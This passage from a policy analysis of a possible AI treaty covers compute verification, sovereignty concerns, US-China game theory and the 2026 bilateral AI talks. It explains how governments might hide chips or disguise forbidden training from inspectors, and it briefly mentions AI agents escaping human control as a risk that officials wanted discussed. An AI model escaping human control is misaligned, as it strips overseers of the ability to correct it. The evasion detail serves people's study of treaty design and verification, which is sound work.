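Governments could avoid the uncertainty by asking the WTO for a waiver. They obtained one in 2003 for the Kimberley Process, whose members refuse rough diamonds from non-member countries to stop rebel armies from using diamonds to fund wars. The WTO's founding treaty allows a waiver by a three-quarters vote, but members normally decide by consensus, so a single opponent could cause a long delay. Even without a waiver, a country outside the treaty that won a WTO case might struggle to enforce the ruling while the Appellate Body has no judges. WTO law would therefore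 affect the terms of an AI treaty more than it would stop governments from making one.

### What inspectors could check

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the verification of an AI treaty into three jobs: tracking new chips, monitoring chips in declared data centres, and finding hidden ones.

New chips are the easiest to track because so few companies can make them. Taiwan's TSMC produces almost all the most advanced chips, three firms supply the special memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could count chips as they left the factory.

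They could then check where the chips went. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates video inspections of data centres as fairly well established but only moderately effective. It rates two other methods as potentially more effective: asking owners at short notice to return randomly chosen chips, and timing how quickly a chip answers a trusted computer. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a signal goes out and back within two milliseconds, the chip cannot be more than 300 kilometres from that computer. Exporters do not yet use either method for this purpose. The United States already wants to know where its exported chips end up, so it could test both methods without waiting for a treaty.

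Declared chips need closer attention, because a data centre can use the same hardware to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. The two activities use power and networks differently. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites software that recognised training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested such software against people trying to disguise their work.

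Inspectors could also check a developer's training records. The developer would give them its code, its data and copies of the model's weights saved at intervals. Inspectors would then repeat a few randomly chosen stretches of training to see whether they got the same weights. They would still need to be sure that the developer had not left other training out of the records. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that methods for proving which data went into a model are not ready for use.

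Ansari examined 20 hardware methods and found that the ones most needed for a treaty are among the least mature, such as chips that reliably count their own calculations. Nvidia's H100 already has counters, but engineers built them to find faults, and an owner might be able to tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If work started now, they would be common between about 2032 and 2034.

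Inspectors could rely on imperfect equipment. Ansari proposes the standard that nuclear inspectors use, which allows a seal to be breakable as long as it shows that someone has broken it. Koopmanschap and Barten note that inspectors who cannot tell what a group of chips is doing could insist on switching it off. That would work, but a company with billions of dollars of idle hardware would soon ask its government to leave the treaty.

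**Hidden chips** are the hardest problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite research that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. They think further work could identify many of the rest but would still leave about a million unaccounted for. Satellites can usually spot a data centre with 10,000 H100s because of its cooling equipment. A data centre with 1,000 looks like an ordinary commercial building, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a government might be able to hide a site with even 100,000.

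A hidden site of modest size could do a lot. If each H100 delivers 400 trillion useful calculations a second, training would take roughly this long:

| Hidden H100s | 10²⁴ calculations | 10²⁵ calculations | 10²⁶ calculations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 10 months | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 10 months |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

MIRI's proposed treaty sets a limit of 10²⁴ calculations. A government could exceed that within a month using 1,000 chips, which satellites would probably miss. A limit of 10²⁶ would be far easier to monitor by satellite, but it would allow much more powerful models.

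Insiders as well as satellites could expose anyone who cheated on an AI treaty. Someone has to buy the chips, supply the power and do the research, and any of these people might talk. But cheats might also find new places to hide data centres, such as under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that nobody had seriously investigated whether inspectors could detect them there.

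For verification, then, a large AI data centre resembles a uranium plant, while a small one is more like the laboratories that made the Biological Weapons Convention so hard to police. Engineered biology has fewer choke points, though governments could require companies that make custom DNA to screen their orders. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* argues that existing international law provides a basis for this duty, but expects governments to struggle to agree on explicit rules.

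### Why limits on computation weaken

Limits on training computation assume that dangerous models need a lot of it. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10²⁶ operations. A 2023 American order, since revoked, required developers to report training above that level, so it would not have covered these models. Two of the treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training only above 10²⁷, so they would not have stopped these models either.

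Hidden training becomes easier every year as methods improve. If developers need only a third as much computation each year to reach a given level of ability, a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations to train today would take about 1.2 × 10²⁴ in four years. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s could then train it in less than four days, instead of ten months.

Developers can also add computation after training. Ansari (2026) suggests in *Beyond Training* that a model that makes repeated attempts might need only 10²⁴ training calculations to gain an ability that would take 10²⁶ in a model that answers at once. The European and American thresholds do not count this later computation. Companies already sell tools that could help monitor how people use AI models, but Ansari rates none of the methods as adequate against a government that runs the model itself.

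Members of an AI treaty could keep lowering its limit, and the Montreal Protocol offers a legal precedent. Its members may tighten the schedule for a chemical already on the list, and the change binds all of them after six months without a new ratification. They could do this by majority vote, though in practice they wait for consensus. Nearly every country has accepted this arrangement for refrigerants, but sovereigntists object to giving an AI agency that kind of power. The comparison is less helpful in practical terms, because each cut in an AI limit would bring more companies and smaller buildings under the treaty, while Montreal closed down an industry that kept shrinking.

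A limit on the number of chips outside monitored sites should last longer than a limit on each training run. Kaplan still calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since finding better methods takes many experiments. Fewer unmonitored chips would mean fewer secret experiments, even if the final training run needed little computation. This limit would also weaken as chips improved and developers learned to combine ordinary computers over the internet, so it would only be a temporary solution.

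### What a trial would have to show

Governments could learn a lot from a trial before signing a treaty. Two friendly countries could each let a team hide chips on its territory and challenge the other country's inspectors to find them. Some teams would set up undeclared sites of 1,000 or 10,000 chips. Others would disguise forbidden training inside a declared data centre as ordinary customer use. The inspectors would not know how many violations there were, and some of the sites they checked would have none.

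The number of tests matters because inspectors who miss one violation in ten would still have about a 4% chance of catching all 30 violations in 30 tests. Inspectors would also have to be quick. Finding a site after six months is little use if training the model took three days, unless governments can still seize the chips and the model's weights.

The case for a treaty would be stronger if inspectors caught nearly all disguised training and most hidden 10,000-chip sites before anyone could finish a dangerous model, raised few false alarms and did not learn companies' secrets. It would be weaker if they missed half of the 10,000-chip sites even with a friendly government's help, since a hostile government would hide them better. Finding few of the 1,000-chip sites would matter less, provided that dangerous models still needed more chips than that. Evaluators should therefore test the best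 models that developers can build with little computation, and do so every year.

A successful trial between friendly countries would answer only half of the sceptic's case, because it could not show whether a government would punish a powerful violator. Syria's experience shows that treaty members may do little even after inspectors have proved a violation. Countries could commit to penalties in advance, for example by agreeing that chip deliveries to a violator stop automatically unless a large majority votes to continue them. If a great power refused to accept such a rule, that would be good evidence that it did not expect the treaty to bind it.

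## Who would control global rules on technology?

Even a treaty that inspectors could enforce might mainly serve the countries that ran it. Sovereigntists and anti-globalisation campaigners, who disagree about much else, both suspect that whoever holds power sets the so-called global rules. A strong state can get its way through trade deals, its control of chips and AI models that others need, or its votes and money in international bodies.

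### What Malaysia promised

Donald Trump announced a 24% tariff on Malaysian goods in April 2025. He cut it to 19% in August after talks, and on 26 October he and Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, signed the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade. The agreement exempted 1,711 kinds of product, about 12% of Malaysia's exports to the United States, according to Fulcrum's *Malaysia-US Agreement on Reciprocal Tariffs*. In return, Malaysia pledged $240 billion in investments and purchases, according to The Diplomat's *Malaysia Has Not Informed US of Withdrawal From Trade Deal* (2026).

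In the main text from the White House, "Malaysia shall" appears more than 40 times and "the United States shall" three times. The three American duties are to apply the lower tariff, work on easing trade in defence equipment, and consider helping to finance investment in Malaysia. Four of Malaysia's duties go well beyond tariffs.

| Article | What Malaysia must do | Room it leaves |
|---|---|---|
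| **3.3** | Consult Washington before signing a digital trade agreement that "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests" | Malaysia does not need Washington's consent |
| **5.1** | Match American import restrictions on other countries, if Washington says they concern its security | The two sides can agree on a timetable |
| **5.2** | Align with "all unilateral export controls in force by the United States" | Malaysia acts through its own regulatory process |
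| **5.3** | Avoid trade agreements that jeopardise essential American interests, or risk losing the deal and facing the April 2025 tariff | Washington must consult first |

Many Malaysians were furious about the agreement. Former prime minister Mahathir Mohamad said it "hands over our country to America", according to Free Malaysia Today's *US firms given Bumi status under Anwar-Trump trade pact, claims Dr M* (2025). The Islamist party PAS, the largest single party in Parliament, considered going to court, the Lowy Institute reports. Tengku Zafrul, the minister who negotiated the deal, told reporters that Article 3.3 was "not mandatory" and "just consultation" (Newswav). His former ministry later added that no clause let outsiders override Malaysian law, according to Bernama's *Agreement On Reciprocal Trade Does Not Override Malaysian Laws*.

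Mahathir exaggerated, since either side can leave on 180 days' notice. Tengku Zafrul was half right. Malaysia must consult, because the text uses the word "shall", but it may then ignore the advice. Doing so would be risky if Washington decided that a digital agreement counted as a "preferential economic agreement" under Article 5.3. The ministry was right that no American official could strike down a Malaysian law, though Malaysia would have had to write new laws to match American ones.

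For AI, the export-control clause is the most far-reaching. Suppose the United States banned companies from renting advanced chips to Chinese developers. Malaysia, which hosts many data centres, would have to enforce a similar ban on its own companies. If the next president tightened or dropped the ban, Malaysia would be expected to follow. It would have no vote on the original ban or the change. Malaysia could argue that the agreement's phrase "in force" covers only the controls that existed when the deal began, but the agreement provides no tribunal to settle that dispute.

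A government could spread a good safety rule the same way, much faster than by negotiating a treaty, but its partners would get whatever rule it favoured at the time.

### A void agreement that still counts

On 20 February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that a 1977 emergency law did not authorise most of Trump's 2025 tariffs, which removed the legal basis for the 19% rate. On 15 March Malaysia's new trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, declared the agreement "null and void". His government retracted this the next day and reconfirmed it the day after, according to CSIS's *The Latest on Southeast Asia*. An American official told The Diplomat that Malaysia had sent no notice of withdrawal and that Washington expected it to "uphold its commitments".

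The agreement both sides were arguing about had never taken effect. Johari told Parliament on 23 June that neither country had ratified it, according to The Star's *When trade deals turn to dust* (2026). Fulcrum points out that the digital and security clauses never depended on the emergency law, so Washington could attach new tariffs to the deal and keep the rest.

The Trump administration soon found other legal grounds for tariffs. It imposed a temporary 10% tariff on most countries, then replaced this on 24 July with tariffs under Section 301, the law it has also used against foreign digital rules. Malaysia's rate was 10%, while Thailand, Vietnam, Singapore and the Philippines faced 12.5%. Economists thought Malaysia's lower rate depended on it carrying out promised reforms (Yusof, 2026, *Why Malaysia’s 10% US tariff advantage may be short lived*).

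In November USTR (2026) found that excess industrial capacity in 14 economies burdened American commerce. Malaysiakini's *'You promised us 19pct'* (2026) reports that the agency proposed additional tariffs of up to 18% on Malaysian goods and was considering up to 25% if Malaysia's commitments under the agreement proved unsatisfactory. No new tariffs will take effect before a hearing on 25 January. The Korea Times' *US proposes tariffs over excess production* (2026) reports that Washington capped its proposed rates at the levels in its trade deals. Johari therefore now relies on the agreement he called void when he insists that total tariffs must not exceed the 19% it sets.

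This is good evidence for the critics. The United States can punish Malaysia for neglecting promises that neither side has ratified, while Malaysia can only appeal to the same promises. But American control was far from complete. Malaysia put off ratification for months, and in late November it still faced a lower tariff than the one it had accepted. The judges who helped it most were Americans interpreting American law, and they had no duty to consider Malaysian interests.

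### What "sovereign AI" can buy

A country can refuse a trade deal more easily than it can do without the leading AI models. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which found that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI. All fifty top-ranked models come from those two countries.

Many governments have responded by funding "sovereign AI", meaning AI they can build or run at home. Woodward and Rogoyski think almost none of these governments can build frontier models. The cost of a leading model's final training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020 and should pass $1 billion by 2027. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power. Isambard-AI, the supercomputer at the centre of Britain's programme, draws about 5 megawatts.

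Spending alone has not made countries independent in AI. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put $148 billion into AI since early 2024, but it still depends on American chips and accepted limits on its cooperation with China to get them. About 70% of the national projects in the index have a foreign partner, usually an American one.

Older abilities are much cheaper. Woodward and Rogoyski report that better methods halve the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a country willing to be two years behind needs roughly an eighth as much. A government can run downloaded or licensed models in its own data centres for tens of millions to a few hundred million dollars, and adapt one to a national language for less than $10 million. Woodward and Rogoyski also advise governments to use suppliers from both producer states and to keep copies of model weights,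 and enough chips to run them, in their own countries.

This is a sensible precaution for a hospital or a power company. It does much less for a country that wants a say in what developers may build, because a ministry with a good two-year-old model still cannot inspect next year's model before its release. Countries that make essential parts have more bargaining power. Both producer states depend on Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines for the most advanced chips, so the Netherlands could demand a larger role in an AI treaty than its population would suggest.

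### Who would hold the keys to the chips

Some proposals would enforce an AI treaty through the chips themselves. Chips could be built to run large jobs only if they received a new licence every few months. The licence would carry a digital signature, which any chip could check but only the holder of a secret key could produce. Whoever held the key could stop data centres in other countries from running large jobs by not issuing new licences.

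If an American company or agency held it, China would have good reason to refuse the chips. Chinese regulators already summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected back doors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied there were any.

Governments could split the key so that several of them had to sign each licence. Suppose there are five holders:

| Signatures needed | Holders who could together license a forbidden project | Holders who could together shut down everyone's chips |
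|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

If one of the five holders' signatures is enough, a corrupt holder can help someone cheat, but if all five must sign, any holder can blackmail the world by refusing. Requiring three of the five is a reasonable compromise, but only if the holders are independent. Two producer states and an ally of each would fill four of the places, and the fifth holder would often decide disputes between the two sides.

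A split key also gives little protection against the chip's designer, who could hide a second key in the hardware. Other countries would need to examine the designs and take apart randomly chosen chips. A system in which chips only recorded their work for inspectors would enforce less, but it would give nobody the power to switch the chips off.

### Votes, money and seats

International bodies divide power in very different ways.

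| Body | How it votes | Who can block a decision |
|---|---|---|
| **WTO** | One vote each, but by consensus in practice | Any member |
| **International Monetary Fund (IMF)** | Votes mostly follow each member's financial share | The United States, on decisions that need 85% |
| **UN General Assembly** | One vote each | No single country, but most resolutions don't bind |
| **UN Security Council** | Nine votes out of 15 | The United States, China, Russia, Britain or France |
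| **International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) board** | One vote for each of its 35 members | No single country |

The IMF comes closest to the unequal control that critics fear. The United States has about 16.5% of the votes, just enough to veto the largest decisions. China has about 6%, although it produces roughly a sixth of world output. In 2010 members agreed to give emerging economies a larger share of the votes, but the US Congress took five years to approve the change.

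The WTO looks fairer, and its consensus rule protects poor countries from new obligations they oppose. But the same rule let one member disable the Appellate Body. Equal votes also help a government less if it cannot afford specialists in Geneva, because some members settle many details in small meetings before the others see a text.

In the UN General Assembly, Tuvalu's vote counts as much as India's. Giving small countries an equal say suits advisory bodies. The UN's new scientific panel on AI has 40 experts, with no more than two of any nationality, and this mix probably improves its advice. But the United States and China would not let a majority of small countries decide which AI models their companies may train.

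The IAEA and the Montreal Protocol have more useful arrangements. The IAEA's outgoing board picks 13 members of the next board, mainly for their advanced nuclear technology, and all the agency's members elect the other 22 by region. Under the Montreal Protocol, a vote to tighten limits needs a two-thirds majority that includes most of the developing countries and most of the other countries.

If that formula were applied to AI and one group contained only the two producer states, the United States and China, a majority would require both, so each would have a veto. Adding the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which supply essential machines, materials or memory, would make three of five a majority, so neither producer could block a decision alone. That would also give both a reason to stay out. Taiwan, which makes most of the best chips, is not a UN member, but an AI body could admit customs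 territories as well as states, as the WTO does.

Funding can matter as much as votes. The United States pays 22% of the UN's regular budget and China about 20%. After the United States announced that it would leave the World Health Organization, the WHO cut its planned budget for 2026–27 by about a fifth. An AI agency would be less vulnerable to a member's withdrawal if it had its own income. If companies bought $200 billion of AI chips a year, a 0.1% levy would raise $200 million, roughly what the IAEA spends on nuclear inspections.

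### Could the enforcer become a tyrant?

Immanuel Kant warned in 1795 that a single world monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan worries that a totalitarian world government might not collapse. Totalitarian governments have often weakened when a new leader lost faith in the system, partly by comparing it with freer and richer countries. Under a totalitarian world government, there would be no such countries. Caplan put the chance at 5% that one will emerge in the next thousand years and then last for another thousand. That is only a guess, but even a small chance of something so bad and lasting deserves attention.

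An AI inspectorate would be much weaker than a world government, but it would know the location of every large data centre and might be able to shut them all down. It would be far more dangerous if it also ran the only laboratory allowed to build the most capable models, as some plans for a joint international project could require. Anyone who took control of that agency would have no technological rival. An inspectorate without its own models or soldiers would be far less useful to a would-be tyrant, which is a strong reason to keep inspection separate from model building.

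Governments could also divide the work of enforcement. The IAEA, for example, can report a country to the Security Council but relies on member states to carry out any sanctions, so no single official controls the whole process. But dividing the work can also let guilty governments escape punishment, as in 2017, when Russia and China vetoed sanctions on Syria over its use of chemical weapons.

Sunset clauses, which end a power on a fixed date unless members renew it, are a less certain protection because members can make the power permanent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. An expiry date on the main limits would also be dangerous, since developers could prepare to race as soon as the limits ended. It makes more sense to let emergency powers expire and keep the main limits until members change them.

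A leading state can also restrain itself first. In 1967 President Johnson offered to open American civilian nuclear plants to international inspectors, although the planned Non-Proliferation Treaty would not require it. He wanted to reassure countries such as West Germany that inspections would not put only their industries at a disadvantage. The United States could make a similar offer for its data centres. A promise without inspections would be less reassuring. Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders in 1994, when Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, but seized Crimea in 2014.

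### The alternative is also rule by a few

Without common rules, access to the most capable AI depends on two countries' export officials, a few companies' terms of service, and whatever bargains other governments can strike, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Washington published no criteria before its June 2026 order against Anthropic's models, and at first it exempted no allies. China could stop its companies from publishing model weights just as suddenly, and nobody in Kenya or Malaysia could appeal against either government's decision.

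A race could also produce a tyranny if one government got far enough ahead to dominate the others. Suppose the chance of this is 3% without a treaty and 1% with one, and the treaty adds a 1% chance that its enforcer becomes a tyrant. Someone who cared only about avoiding tyranny should then support the treaty, because the total risk falls from 3% to about 2%. If the enforcer were badly designed and its risk were 3%, the total would be about 4%, and the same person should oppose the treaty. Nobody knows the real figures, but governments have some control over the risk from the enforcer when they write the treaty.

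Competition between the United States and China gives other countries bargaining power, because they can threaten one with buying from the other. A treaty between only those two could turn competing suppliers into a cartel, so it would worry other countries even if both governments meant well. To replace the bargaining power they lost, those countries would need the treaty to guarantee them access to existing AI models.

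### A design that might satisfy the critics

Many critics on both sides could probably live with an agency on these terms:

- **A narrow job:** it could limit the largest training runs and the computing power outside monitored sites, but would have no authority over speech, employment or ordinary uses of AI.
- **Two majorities:** tighter limits would need the support of most technology-leading countries and most of the others.
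- **Short emergency powers:** a small board could freeze a project for 30 days. The freeze would end unless the full council confirmed it.
- **Divided control:** inspectors, judges and key-holders would answer to different bodies, and the agency would build no frontier models.
- **Reasons and compensation:** the agency would publish its reasons, apart from genuine secrets, and pay for mistakes.

The emergency board exists because councils are slow. Tighter limits under the Montreal Protocol bind members only six months after they agree on them, whereas a letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to disable its models within days. A forbidden training run at a hidden site might take only three days, so even a board that met overnight would need the host government's help, or an off switch in the chips, to stop the run in time.

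A wrongful 30-day freeze on a $4 billion cluster that lasts four years would waste about $80 million of the cluster's value, not counting lost customers. The agency would need reserves or insurance to pay claims for such losses, and fear of paying them might make the board hesitate when it should act.

Sovereigntists would still dislike an order that their own government had voted against. The treaty could let a country refuse such an order and lose its chip deliveries, much as a WTO member can keep a law that breaks WTO rules and accept retaliation. National governments would then keep the final decision, but a rich country with a large stock of chips could continue a dangerous project for months.

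Changing the limits would be slower still. If developers each year needed only a third as much computation as the year before to get the same result, and the council took two years to agree on a change, the limit would by then be nine times too high. Governments could avoid this by writing yearly reductions into the original treaty and letting the two majorities vote to halt them. Legislatures would approve the whole schedule when they ratified the treaty, and the limits would keep tightening if the council deadlocked.

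## Will the leading AI states accept shared limits?

An AI agency could do little unless the United States and China, the two producer states, both accepted its limits. Each would like the other to slow down, but each fears falling behind if it slows down first. Whether they can agree depends heavily on how dangerous they think the race is.

### A game between two countries

Suppose two countries can each either restrain their riskiest AI projects or race ahead with them. If both hold back, each scores zero. A country that races alone gains 10 points from its lead, and the other loses 10. If both race, neither gets a lasting lead, and each loses 2 points from the effort of racing.

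Racing can also cause a catastrophe in which each country loses 100 points. The table shows one country's expected score at three levels of risk, where the chance of catastrophe if only one country races is 4%, 12% or 20%. If both race, the chance is 1.5 times as high, because the second racer adds less danger than the first.

| | 4% | 12% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both restrain** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
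| **It races, its rival restrains** | +6 | −2 | −10 |
| **It restrains, its rival races** | −14 | −22 | −30 |
| **Both race** | −8 | −20 | −32 |

At 4%, a country does better by racing no matter what its rival does. So both race, and each ends up with −8 instead of zero. This is the same prisoner's dilemma as in the tariff game, and RAND's *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* applies that model to AI.

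At 12%, each country does best by copying the other. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, because neither country gains by changing course alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. Boris Babic and Brian Wong argued in Fortune (2026) that competition over AI looks more like a stag hunt than a race. At 20%, a country does best by restraining itself even if its rival races.

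With these numbers, racing is always better below 10% and restraint is always better above 16%. In between, a country should restrain itself only if it is confident enough that its rival will too. It must be at least 71% sure at 11%, 50% sure at 12%, and 9% sure at 15%. Wagman (2026) likewise argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident that the other is constrained. She thinks shared warning signs and enforceable brakes could provide that confidence even if the two countries are not friends.

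The two governments also need similar beliefs about the chance of a catastrophe. If American officials put it at 12% and Chinese officials put it at 4%, China will race whatever the United States does, and the Americans will race too if they realise this. A country has less reason to hold back if it expects most of the damage to fall on others. A country that would lose only 40 points in a catastrophe would race against a restrained rival unless the chance exceeded 25%.

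The value of winning matters just as much. If a lead were worth 50 points instead of 10, a country would take a 50% risk of catastrophe to get it. An essay in Lawfare describes the common belief that the first country to build smarter-than-human AI could dominate the world forever. The essay rejects the conclusion that the United States must therefore race, and argues that a truce makes more sense the closer the competition is.

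These points are invented, and a different assumption could produce a different game. If the second country to race added as much danger as the first, the middle range would become a game of chicken, in which each country races if it expects the other to back down.

### Is restraint rational?

The law professors Craig Martin and Michael Kelly argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026) that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), they add that governments can constrain how companies develop and release frontier models in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

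In the example, both countries prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing at every level of risk. But at a 4% risk each would still gain by cheating, so Martin and Kelly's conclusion holds only if governments think the danger is fairly high or can punish cheats. The threat of racing later can deter cheating, as the threat of retaliation does with tariffs, if the victim notices in time to catch up. It fails if a few months of secret work would give the cheat a permanent lead. The argument therefore depends heavily on audits, and some of the methods inspectors would need are still immature.

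The strongest objection to a freeze is that it would favor the United States, whose companies are ahead. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not agree to stay in second place permanently. Suppose a freeze is worth 3 points to the United States and −3 to China. At a 12% risk, China would score −2 by racing alone and −3 by keeping the freeze, so it would race.

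Salib wants the United States to be ready to threaten trade restrictions unless China agrees to the freeze. If the restrictions lowered China's payoff by 2 points, racing alone would bring it −4 and the freeze would become the better choice. But China can restrict trade too, as it did with rare earth exports in 2025. A less hostile solution would be a common limit somewhat above today's best American models, which would let China catch up before both countries stopped. The United States would have to give up its lead, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent considers the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

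China Books Review's *Before parity* draws a similar lesson from the Cold War. It predicts that credible talks on controlling AI will not happen until China has comparable capabilities, as the Soviet Union eventually did with nuclear weapons. Until then, it proposes a "defensive catch-up period" whenever a new model far exceeds the state of the art. China would promise the same restraint if one of its models took the lead.

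If this is right, American chip controls give Washington something to trade away, but the better they work, the longer China may refuse to discuss limits. The nuclear comparison is imperfect because most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty accepted permanent inferiority, though few of them had hoped to lead the nuclear race.

### What governments have agreed

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Governments that ratify it must ensure that public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also assess risks and provide a remedy for people who suffer harm. For private companies, each government may either apply the treaty's duties or take other suitable measures.

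The Council of Europe's AI convention would do little to stop a dangerous training run. It does not cover national defence, lets governments exempt their national security work, and mostly excludes research on systems not yet in use. It takes effect only after five signatories, including at least three Council members, ratify it, and it binds only those that ratify. The United States signed under President Biden but has not ratified it, and China has not signed.

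The UN's scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance have wider membership but no power to set limits. Both date from August 2025 and cover only non-military AI. The panel assesses research, and governments discuss its findings at the Dialogue, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. China, unlike the United States, supports the Dialogue.

In July 2025 China's Premier Li Qiang also called for a World AI Cooperation Organization, which the government wants to base in Shanghai. Chinese officials have presented it mainly as a way to coordinate rules and share AI with poorer countries. The proposal is not binding, and a body with those aims would not necessarily restrict China's own developers. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) found the US and Chinese governments moving further apart.

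### The American and Chinese talks of 2026

The US and Chinese governments have made more progress with each other, agreeing at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to hold new talks on AI safety. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former officials thought the talks could help Washington even if they produced no agreement, because they could reveal China's progress and weaknesses.

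Bessent then pressed for a system to report AI incidents. He discussed an emergency hotline with Chinese officials on the weekend before Xi Jinping's September visit to Washington. Sing Tao Daily's *China and the US to restart AI safety dialogue in Shenzhen* (2026) reports that Bessent wanted the talks to cover risks including AI agents escaping human control.

On 24 September, a spokesman for China's commerce ministry said China and the US had held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks (Qin, 2026, *China and the US held their first dialogue on AI*). American and Chinese officials had already met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, so this dialogue was the first only within the trade talks.

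When Xi's visit ended, each government published its own account of what they had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and a channel for reporting incidents. It said the next exchange would be "by November". China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue" and said the next exchange would be "in November".

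*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to adopt Trump's term, but the Chinese version did not use it. The difference is trivial, but it shows the risk of relying on separate announcements. Berkowitz also found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report.

Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent was more ambitious on 10 November, when he expected the dialogue to cover methods of testing advanced models, according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after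 an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new American limits on renting chips to Chinese companies took effect. Officials had talked about AI in September, but there was no clear public sign that they had held the promised November round of the dialogue. Public accounts of the Shenzhen meeting describe a conversation between the leaders and mention no separate session. On 24 November, a caption in Abiri's *What should the US-China AI dialogue discuss next?* (Caixin, 2026) still described the next round as due that month.

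The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed on human control of military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of the promise. In one, humans would take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, AI could not launch a "major military operation" alone, which would still allow it to launch smaller attacks without humans.

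*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the promise would work. An officer who approved a hundred targets an hour would have little control over the decisions, despite being involved in every one. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) says only that Xi wanted AI to remain under human control, and does not mention military decisions.

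| | Signed or announced? | Whom does it bind? | To do what? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Council of Europe convention** | Signed | States that ratify it, once it is in force | Protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law from misuse of AI |
| **UN panel and Global Dialogue** | Created by a UN vote | Nobody | Nothing; they assess evidence and discuss it |
| **World AI Cooperation Organization** | Announced by China | Nobody, as a proposal | Nothing, as a proposal |
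| **US–China dialogue and incident channel** | Announced by both | Neither in law | Hold talks and report incidents |
| **Human control of military AI** | Announced by Washington | Neither in law | Involve a person in at least major operations |

The American and Chinese promises would still be useful if both governments kept them. Yicai Global's *Fiercer China-US AI Rivalry Calls for Closer Cooperation* (2026) asks how officials would know whether an AI system that caused a cyberattack abroad had malfunctioned or was acting for criminals or a government. A quick call could stop a country from retaliating for an accident. The University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that the United States can benefit from cooperating on safety without trusting China or slowing down.

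The hotline is weak evidence that either country would accept limits, because even a government determined to race would want a hotline. The political scientist Sarah Kreps told ABC News (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but their belief in AI's competitive value makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

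### The companies' proposals

AI companies face a similar game. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a slowdown in September, he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, ABC News reports. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said competition between American companies should not justify recklessness.

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company could pass each limit only after showing it had adequate safeguards, and the limits would change over time. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they suggested measuring ability by perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

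Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance, its perplexity is 8, and a better model scores lower. Measuring it takes little computation and produces a single number. Unlike a limit on training computation, a limit based on perplexity would also account for better training methods, at least when they improved a model's predictions.

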